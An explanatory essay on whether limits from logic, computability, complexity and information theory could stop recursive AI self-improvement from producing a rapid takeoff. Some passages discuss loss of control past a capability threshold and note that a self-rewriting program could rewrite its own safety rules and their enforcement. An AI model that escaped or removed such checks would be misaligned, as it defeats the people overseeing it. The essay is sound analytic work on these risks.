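# Whether fundamental limits on AI self-improvement could prevent a rapid capability takeoff

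## What a rapid takeoff is and what could stop it

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the training process, and a more capable successor can help more with the model after it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Some of them expect it to produce a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them within months or a few years. Others expect the process to run into a limit first. Possible limits include the laws of logic and physics, shortages of data and chips, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

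*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on how a rapid takeoff could unfold, gives several reasons to worry about its speed. Capabilities would probably grow faster than AI safety research, and faster than a society can respond. A single AI with aims its makers did not intend could corrupt every later system. And if each release is much more capable than the one before, nobody gets the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems cause.

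Forecasters have defined "far beyond" more precisely in different ways, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects some sixty years of attempts. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts from an AI that matches the top human researcher in the field, works more quickly, and costs so little that a company can use many copies at once. The AI at the next stage surpasses that system by twice as much as that system surpasses an average researcher at a leading AI company. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. The two measures can disagree, since AI could advance rapidly inside a laboratory for some time before economic statistics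 changed much.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper mostly about how the brain might work. The argument takes up three sentences of it, and runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
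2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. Good took for granted that each machine would design the next, but repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, the successor designs one 25% more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is ever 2.4 times as capable as the first. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise about returns, meaning how much each gain in intelligence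 improves a machine's ability to design other machines.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it is right, a process that begins with gains of 50% per round continues at roughly that rate, and after twenty rounds capability is more than 3,000 times its starting level. This thesis is the main point in dispute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop depends on some input that stays scarce. The philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher François Chollet have also argued against the premise.

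### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The argument is older than the term "recursive self-improvement", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised in the 2000s. The term's meaning has since drifted. Simon Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it thinks with, not AI taking over the work of a research department.

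AI companies now mostly use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI doing the work of their research departments, though they disagree about how much of that work it must do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and adds that nobody has built one yet. Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds. The term is used even more broadly outside Anthropic. A note by two researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, finds that some people apply it whenever a model's abilities help to improve models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make the percentage growth rate itself rise.

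The broad definition of self-improvement is the useful one for a question about limits. It covers any case in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps further, whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it. A definition that required an explosion would settle the question in advance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the broad definition and includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

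Partial automation is also different from full automation. In an April 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes them by asking what would happen to output if all the humans left. In farming, output would fall to nothing, however good the tractors are. Cotra calls the point at which machines could make any progress alone, even with great difficulty, "adequacy". At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only make a strong program play worse. Cotra sets her own threshold for full automation of AI research a little beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. In April she thought that AI agents left alone would probably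 get stuck and that research would stop within weeks, but she was not certain.

Full automation of AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rapid takeoff. Even a fully automated laboratory will slow down if each new idea is sufficiently harder to find than the last. Research can also speed up a great deal while people still choose the questions. Favaro and Clark think this is the most likely course for now, with AI doing most of the work and people setting its direction.

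As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does part of their research under human supervision. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", also in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's development was about twice as fast as a year earlier.

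### Three things a limit can do

A limit on this process could act in any of three ways, which simple arithmetic can distinguish. In the baseline case, each round of improvement adds 50% to capability.

A ceiling is a level that the process cannot pass. If the ceiling is ten times the starting capability, growth continues as before for five rounds, reaching 7.6 times the start, then stops in the sixth. In practice, growth would probably slow more gradually near a ceiling, but the early rounds may still give little sign of it. A ceiling can also limit only one component. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the best possible efficiency, further work can at most double it, while other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may improve by as much again.

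Diminishing returns can slow progress without such a barrier, because each round yields a smaller proportional gain than the one before. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first gain is one half and each later gain is half the previous one, capability converges to about 2.38 times its starting level, as in the counterexample to Good. If each gain is instead only a tenth smaller than the last, capability still converges, but at about 87 times the start. With gains of one half, one third, one quarter, one fifth and so on, capability never converges. It eventually passes every level, but it rises by the same fixed amount each round, much more slowly than the baseline. Economists make the same distinctions with equations in their growth models.

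| Gain in each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 7.6 | 58 | 3,325 | no bound |
| 50% every time, ceiling at 10 | 7.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5% … | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 50%, 45%, 40.5% … | 5.5 | 16 | 48 | 87 |
| 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% … | 3.5 | 6 | 11 | no bound |

*Capability as a multiple of its starting level.*

A cap on speed delays these multiples without reducing them. In the baseline, suppose the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, because better AI works faster. Eight rounds then take just under 24 months, and in theory any number of further rounds would also fit within 24 months. If no round can take less than three months, because a training run of useful size needs that long, the same eight rounds take 36 months. After that, capability keeps growing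 by a factor of five every year, which is very fast, but the yearly rate no longer rises.

Slow steps that AI cannot shorten have a similar effect. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If human review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI cuts everything else to nothing, the project goes only ten times faster. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) expects the slow part to be work that no program can mark as right or wrong. He thinks rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, do not imply gains in the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

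### Whether a limit binds

Few people dispute that some limit exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and notes that the solar system has only one star to draw on. The open question is whether any limit is binding, meaning it takes effect early enough to prevent a rapid takeoff.

Suppose, for illustration, that people could lose control of the systems they have built once those systems reach 20 times the starting capability. The baseline process passes that mark in its eighth round. A ceiling at 10 would keep it out of the dangerous range, but a ceiling at 100 would stop it only in round twelve, four rounds too late. Whether diminishing returns prevent the danger similarly depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If they halve each round, the process never comes near 20, but if they shrink by a tenth,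 it passes 20 in round twelve and continues towards 87. Returns diminish and progress converges in both cases, so proving those two properties would not be enough to show that a process is safe.

The effect of a cap on speed depends on how long the delay is. The three-month minimum postpones the eighth round from the end of year two to the end of year three, which is still a rapid takeoff. If every round took a full year, the eighth would finish after eight years, giving governments and safety researchers far more time to prepare. Progress can also be quite dangerous without accelerating beyond the cap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a tenfold speed-up, without changing the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

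None of these numbers comes from measurement. There is no agreed scale of capability for marking where the dangerous range starts, let alone where a ceiling lies, and one ability may keep improving after another reaches its limit. The METR researchers considered the most likely reasons an acceleration would fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for training and experiments, and the possibility that AI gets better at AI research without getting much better at other things. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

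## Limits from logic, computability and complexity

A mathematical proof that self-improvement must stop would settle the question without requiring a way to measure capability. Critics of the idea of a rapid takeoff have tried to derive such a proof from theorems in logic and computer science about what no program can do. Yampolskiy (2015) collected most of these attempts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

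People have been improving AI for about seventy years, using brains and computers to which the same theorems presumably apply. Any argument for a limit on self-improvement that would also have ruled out this progress must contain a mistake.

### Proof and self-trust

The purest design for a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program in which one part works on a task while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, which scores expected future success. It looks for a proof that switching to some new code now gives higher utility than keeping the old code. When the machine finds one, it switches, and the new code may replace everything, including the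 proof searcher. Because the old code could have gone on to find a better rewrite later, the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting.

To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that in some contrived environments the machine would never prove any rewrite useful, and that a machine with limited time and memory would miss some useful rewrites because their proofs are too long to find. He adds that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems to overlook that engineers routinely adopt improvements without proof.

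A later theorem causes more trouble. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is this:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In words, T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when T can already prove P. Even a reliable system therefore cannot prove this for every P. Taking P to be a contradiction gives Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

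In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an AI that builds its successor, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The difficulty arises in four steps:

1. An agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. Its successor follows the same rule and uses the same T.
3. The agent cannot check all the successor's decisions in advance, so it needs a general proof that whenever the successor proves an action good, the action really is good. In symbols, it needs □G(b) → G(b) for every action b, where G(b) means "b is good".
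4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves good.

So the agent cannot approve the successor on general grounds. It could approve one that reasons in a weaker system, because T can prove some weaker systems reliable. But that successor would face the same problem, so every generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the last.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around part of this obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A program that uses it develops a kind of self-trust, in that it comes to treat its own future probabilities as better informed than its present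 ones.

The theory is unfinished. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch first results for agents that maximise expected utility. If an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, and it chooses its whole plan of action at once, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. To show this for a more realistic agent that makes one decision at a time, they must also assume that its separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

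None of this stops developers from building a better AI without a proof. They train a new model, test it and keep it if it does well. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent that rewrites its own code, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with benchmark scores. But testing doesn't provide the certainty of a proof. If each change has an independent 1% chance of doing harm that the tests miss, there is only a 37% chance that 100 changes will all avoid such harm.

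Löb's theorem limits how sure a developer can be that a successor keeps its predecessor's aims, but not how capable the successor is. A careful developer who insisted on proof might stop, while a careless one would carry on, so the theorem is a poor reason to expect a safe outcome.

### Rice's theorem

A theorem also limits testing. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has.

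The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "plays chess well". For any program M, we could write a new program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, plays chess well. The new program has the property exactly when M finishes, so the checker would reveal whether M finishes, which no algorithm can do for every M.

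"More intelligent than the current version" is also a property of behaviour. Yampolskiy concludes that an AI searching through all possible programs could not reliably test the candidates it found.

But a designer only needs to find some programs that are recognisably better, rather than judge every possible program, and can discard any candidate that is too hard to assess. Programmers have proved the correctness of a whole compiler and of an operating-system kernel by writing them with the proof in mind. Yampolskiy agrees that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem. A developer can also run any program for a fixed time and see what it does, although this does not guarantee what it will do afterwards.

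Yampolskiy's survey describes two practical difficulties that are harder to dismiss. The first is that a change may make a system better at chess but worse at poker, so someone has to decide whether it counts as an improvement. The second is that nobody knows how to test intelligence far above the human level. Either problem could slow self-improvement, but how much depends on the quality of the available tests, and Rice's theorem implies nothing about that quality.

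### Kolmogorov complexity

Another argument is that a program cannot create anything more complex than itself. It uses a precise measure: the Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a program p, with no input and no source of randomness, prints a program q. Then the shortest description of p, plus a short instruction to run it, is also a description of q. So

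K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a small constant.

Repeated self-rewriting adds little information to a program. The nth program in a series of self-rewrites can be described by giving the first program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. A million generations therefore add only about 20 bits to the description.

Yampolskiy credits this line of argument to the programmer Matt Mahoney. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney asked for a model in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside information or an outside test to select the best. He later proved the logarithmic bound, which Yampolskiy takes to imply that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

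The mathematics is right, but Kolmogorov complexity is a bad measure of ability, because random noise has the highest complexity of any text of its length. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ competing organisms, roughly as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program, yet it could be far more capable than any organism in the first generation.

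DeepMind's AlphaZero is a real example of a program that gained ability through computation. Its training program contained the rules of chess and a learning method, and within a day of playing against itself, AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the strongest existing chess program. If the random numbers in its training had come from a short formula, the finished player would have had almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as the training program.

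An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, can be short and still run a program of any complexity when given its code. A contribution to *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, an online discussion, uses this example and adds that a machine could improve itself by finding faster programs for the same tasks. In theory the old version could simulate the new one, but the simulation could take too long to be useful.

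Yampolskiy's survey also gives a short proof by contradiction that overlooks this difference. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Since the rewriting was something the program did, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The argument works only if "cannot solve" means "cannot solve even after any amount of self-modification".

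Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system, meaning a mind that receives no input, could never solve certain problems about the behaviour of programs. But he thinks even a civilisation spanning a simulated universe would not reach this limit, so it could hardly prevent a rapid takeoff. A more relevant limit is that a closed system cannot work out facts that its starting information doesn't determine, such as the result of a particular patient's blood test. AI companies get round this by collecting data and running experiments, but the limit becomes important when a model learns mainly from its own output.

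### Hard problems and prediction

A system may be able to recognise improvements but take too long to find them. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is one example. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of such a problem exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. If a method takes twice as long with each extra city, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

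The technologist Ramez Naam has applied this kind of reasoning to the design of AI. In one of his models, a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2, and the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. The AI can put in twice the team's effort, so its successor reaches 2 × √2, or about 2.83. The one after that reaches 3.36, and the series levels off at 4. If the difficulty grew exponentially, the series would level off sooner.

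The writer Gwern Branwen answers Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The model gives every generation the same amount of computing power, whereas a capable AI could obtain more. It also counts levelling off as a failure, although a process that levelled off well above human ability could still transform the world. No theorem justifies the square in the model. Complexity theorists have proved results about exactly specified problems, such as finding the shortest route, and "design a better AI" is not one. Only evidence about research can show how quickly AI research gets harder.

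Theoretical hardness is also a poor guide to difficulty in practice. It concerns worst cases and exact answers, and people rarely need either. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Go becomes extremely hard in theory as the board grows, but AI systems play it far better than any person.

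A small advantage can also matter a lot. Branwen compares the best chess program of 2016 with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that the program would score about 94% in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem.

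Branwen allows for diminishing returns. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still came to control the planet. This is evidence that improvements can have large effects even when returns diminish, although it cannot show how much room remains above human intelligence.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall assumed that a dangerous AI would have to get much better at predicting its environment. Benthall modelled it as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities as data come in. For given starting probabilities and data, there is one correct set of updated probabilities. An AI can rewrite its code to calculate them faster or more accurately, but once it has them exactly, only new data can improve its predictions. Benthall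 concluded that policymakers should worry less about self-modification and more about who has access to data.

The limit is real, but nobody knows how far below it current systems are. Exact Bayesian calculation is NP-hard in general, so any practical system has to approximate. Researchers have repeatedly found algorithms that make better use of the same data and hardware, so earlier systems were some way short of the limit. An AI with access to the internet or a laboratory can also gather more data. Benthall's argument is strongest for an AI that has no outside information and little room left to improve its calculations, which does not describe today's systems.

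### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) proposes a minimum level that a system must reach before self-improvement can keep going. The idea comes from John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He thought that below some critical complexity each machine could build only simpler ones, while above it a machine could build others at least as complex as itself.

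For AI, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critical ability is introspection, by which they mean that a program can simulate its own operation. Nothing about consciousness is involved. The mathematical basis is a theorem by Stephen Kleene. Let f be any computable procedure that turns every program into some program. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e):

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e),

where φₑ is the function that e computes. It follows that a program can work with its own complete source code even if nobody gives it a copy.

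Zhang and colleagues choose a function f that simulates a program for at most T steps, evaluates the result and modifies the program accordingly. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first version has this introspective structure.

The first of two supporting theorems is that an introspective program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of rewrites. In the proof, the program may try every possible text until it reaches the right one, accepting every change along the way. So the theorem shows what such a program could eventually become, but not that it would improve or that it would reach a given program in a reasonable time.

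The second theorem is about necessity. If a finite system can make any chosen change to its own code and still keep this ability, then it must contain a description of its own working parts and an interpreter that can read the description. Two assumptions are needed:

- **Self-containment:** nobody outside the system supplies it with its own code.
- **Directedness:** the system computes each change itself, so the changes are neither random nor the work of someone else. It may still use rewards from outside.

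The proof also assumes that each rewrite outputs a complete new program. A program can change one line of a file without being able to print the rest, so the result may not cover systems that edit themselves piece by piece.

Self-containment is the doubtful assumption when the argument is applied to a takeoff. An AI company keeps its models' weights (the numbers learned in training) and training code in files, and can give its AI agents access to them. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system given its own code this way does not need the introspective structure, but reply that its self-improvement is then not autonomous. Even so, capability could rise very fast at a company whose agents rewrite the training code and train the next model, whether or not any single model can simulate itself. One could also treat the whole automated laboratory as the system, since it already holds a description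 of its models and the machinery to run and change them.

Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. They point out that models normally have no access to their own weights, which are far too large to fit into the text a model can process at once. They describe this as an assessment of existing architectures, not a consequence of the theorems. They leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

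### What a proof could settle

To show that a limit would prevent a takeoff, a theorem would need assumptions that fit real AI development, including outside data, imperfect tests and growing hardware. It would also need to place the limit below dangerous levels of capability, and none of these theorems does. Yampolskiy, who lists all these obstacles, judges that we are "probably very far" from the known upper bounds. He expects that a system that reached them would still look superintelligent to us.

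It is easier to prove that some safety plans cannot work than to prove that a takeoff cannot happen. By Rice's theorem, nobody can build a checker that correctly labels every possible successor as safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues add that a program able to rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any safety rule in that code, along with the part that enforces it. A guarantee that the rule will survive has to come from something the program cannot change, such as separate hardware or people with the power to stop it.

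## Limits on learning from one's own output

AI companies train models partly on text that other models wrote, because the supply of good human writing may be running short. If a model could learn without limit from its own output, a shortage of data would never stop self-improvement. A theorem from information theory appears to rule out such unlimited learning in a closed loop, where the model both generates its training data and judges it.

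### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose a messenger reports the toss of a fair coin and is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 of a possible 1 bit about the toss. If a second, equally reliable messenger hears only the first one's report and passes it on, the second report carries 0.32 bits about the toss.

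The data processing inequality states that no such chain can gain information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

To prove it, split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

Here I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z is connected to X only through Y. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

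Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a closed loop. Let X be the facts a model should learn, and Zₜ the model after round t. If Zₜ generates all the data that train Zₜ₊₁, then X can reach the new model only through the old one, so

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ).

Random sampling makes the data more varied but adds no information about X, because the random numbers are independent of X. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for loops in which the new model starts from the old one's weights.

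Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model is trained on ten tosses, six of them heads, and estimates 60%. The next model is trained only on ten tosses that the first model simulates at 60%, and its estimate is the share of heads among them. Each later model is trained on its predecessor's output in the same way. Averaged over many runs, the estimate stays at 60% and never moves towards 70%. In a single run it drifts, typically to about 15 percentage points from 60% after one round and 40 after ten. Once a sample is all heads or all tails, every later sample is the same. Ninety more tosses of the real coin would instead have cut the typical error to about 5 points.

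The speed of the decline depends on the sample size. If p is the estimate, p(1 − p) measures how varied the simulated tosses are, and each round of N tosses multiplies it by 1 − 1/N on average. With ten tosses per round, 35% of the variety remains after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. With a thousand tosses per round, 95% remains after fifty. With unlimited samples and perfect training, each model would copy the last. So the inequality rules out improvement, but sampling error causes the decline. Researchers call this decline model collapse when it happens in real AI models.

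### Zenil's argument against a singularity

The computer scientist Hector Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turns this into an argument against a singularity, meaning an explosive and unbounded rise in machine intelligence. In each round of Zenil's model, a share α of the training data is real and the rest comes from the current model. The argument has four steps:

1. A singularity requires a system that improves itself without outside help, so α must fall towards zero.
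2. As α falls, the model loses rare cases, because finite samples tend to miss them.
3. The model's picture of the world also drifts, because less and less real data pulls it back.
4. So the loop degenerates, and a singularity would need some other source of correction.

Using several models does not help if they learn only from one another.

The third step depends on how fast α falls. Suppose every round adds an independent error of the same size. With no real data, the typical total error after 100 rounds is ten times the error of one round, and it keeps growing. If 1% of the data in every round is real, the total levels off at about seven times the error of one round, so a small but steady supply of real data is enough to stop the drift.

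Even a share that falls to zero can correct a model's original error, but Zenil's condition requires the shares to add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the original error, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on permanently leave half of it. The new errors in each round must also shrink for the model to settle on the truth.

The first step is the weakest, because a system can operate without people and still get information from outside. In the January 2026 version of his paper, Zenil called degeneration inevitable, but he makes a narrower claim in the current version. He accepts that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking outside evidence, and that a more capable one might design better experiments and instruments. His preferred remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system searches for programs or equations that could have produced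 its data, then tests their predictions. He grants that an ordinary neural network that learned to do this would also meet the requirement.

### When the result holds

The bound on closed loops needs two assumptions:

- Nothing outside the current model carries information about X into the generation, selection or use of the training data.
- The new model does not learn from the original data again.

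For the model to get worse, and not merely stop improving, something must also lose information, such as small samples or imperfect training.

The second assumption rarely fits an AI company, which keeps its original data. If D is that data, the bound becomes I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D), and a model that has extracted only part of the information in D can still be improved upon. An AI that finds a better training algorithm can therefore produce a better successor without new data. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that reads evidence once and then reasons in many steps. Information about the evidence cannot increase from step to step unless the model consults the evidence again.

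In September 2026 Wang and colleagues described how a closed loop runs out of things to learn. They fit a small language model to one round's data, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. They call the difference the learnable information gain, C. If the small model fits perfectly, then

Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁),

where pₜ is the distribution of the data in round t, KL measures how far it has moved since the previous round, and the entropy H measures how varied it is. They prove that C never rises in a contracting loop, meaning one where neither the KL term nor the change in entropy grows from round to round. If both approach zero, so does C.

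The proof assumes contraction rather than deriving it. Wang and colleagues argue that closed loops tend to contract because repeated training on a model's own output narrows what the model produces, and that contraction can fail once outside data enter the loop. C also measures novelty rather than correctness, so random gibberish would score highly because it is hard to predict.

In the main test, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15. C had reached zero in round 3. This loop checked the model's answers against the correct ones, so even a reliable check did not guarantee lasting progress.

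### What an external signal changes

An external signal is information about correctness from outside the model, such as the result of an experiment. If S is the signal, Li and colleagues show that the bound becomes

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

The argument wrongly assumes that X can reach the new model only through the old one. A training signal can also add information that the old model lacks. A single pass-or-fail verdict adds at most one bit, and only when both results are equally likely. If the model can already predict the verdict with 99% confidence, the verdict adds at most about 0.08 bits on average, so the model learns little from tests that are far too easy or far too hard.

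Zenil compared a loop that learned only from its own predictions with two that received true data, using 48 hidden rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. Every loop started from the same eight digits of a sequence and ran for 14 rounds. The loop that accepted its own predictions as evidence ended with 54% accuracy on later digits, little better than guessing, and identified one rule. A loop that learned the true value of one randomly chosen digit per round reached 99% and identified 42 rules. The third loop, which requested the digit its leading candidate rules disagreed about most, identified all 48. All three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency did not show which were learning.

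### Information and ability

Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity are poor measures of ability. A model that already contains the rules of a game gains no Shannon information from simulating it, but it can still learn to play it much better, as AlphaZero did with chess.

Go is a finite game, so its rules determine the best move in every position, and a computer with unlimited time could find it by working through every continuation. Anyone who knows the rules therefore has all the Shannon information about the best moves. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nobody can do the calculation. In 2017 AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Along the way it found opening sequences new to professional players.

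Self-play can improve a system's ability without adding information, because mutual information does not measure the computation needed to use what is already there. It therefore does not violate the data processing inequality. Similarly, in mathematics, the axioms determine which statements have proofs, but finding a proof can take centuries.

Zenil also tested whether extra computation could improve predictions from fixed evidence. He gave a program 16 digits of a sequence, and it searched for rules that fitted them. As the search extended to longer rules, its accuracy on the next 64 digits rose to 75%, against 54% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. The comparison favours the search because its candidates included the right rule, but the result still shows that prediction can improve without new data. Wang and colleagues cite a newer measure, epiplexity, which counts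 only the information that an observer with limited computing power can learn. A limit on self-improvement based on epiplexity would be more relevant, but the data processing inequality does not imply one.

Even with a reliable way to check its answers, a model may gain only modestly from learning from them. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that learned from its own answers using an automatic verifier and no stronger model. The trained model did better than the original when given few attempts per problem, but the original solved more problems when both had many attempts. Training had made existing ability easier to use without extending it. The paper also cites reports that longer training with rewards can produce new abilities.

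### Whether the evaluator can improve

Zenil responds to the example of games by arguing that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended work in language, reasoning or the physical world. But an imperfect verifier can still provide information. Li and colleagues point out that a verifier's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while its systematic errors accumulate.

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and a checker accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The model then trains on 85 answers, 5 of which (about 6%) are wrong. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains that repeating the process with the same checker cannot remove these errors, because nothing in the loop distinguishes them from correct answers.

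A stricter checker can help a model learn from its own output. A solution may reach the correct answer, 45, even though one step contains the error 9 × 5 = 50. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) presents a method that recalculates every step and rejects such solutions, and accuracy kept rising over successive rounds of training. This works because arithmetic has an independent test for each step.

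In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the signals available for self-improvement from most to least reliable: proof checkers, the results of running code, AI judges, and a model's own confidence. Self-improvement tends to be stronger where the signal is more reliable, though the survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The less reliable signals cover more kinds of task, so tasks without good tests depend on the weakest evaluators.

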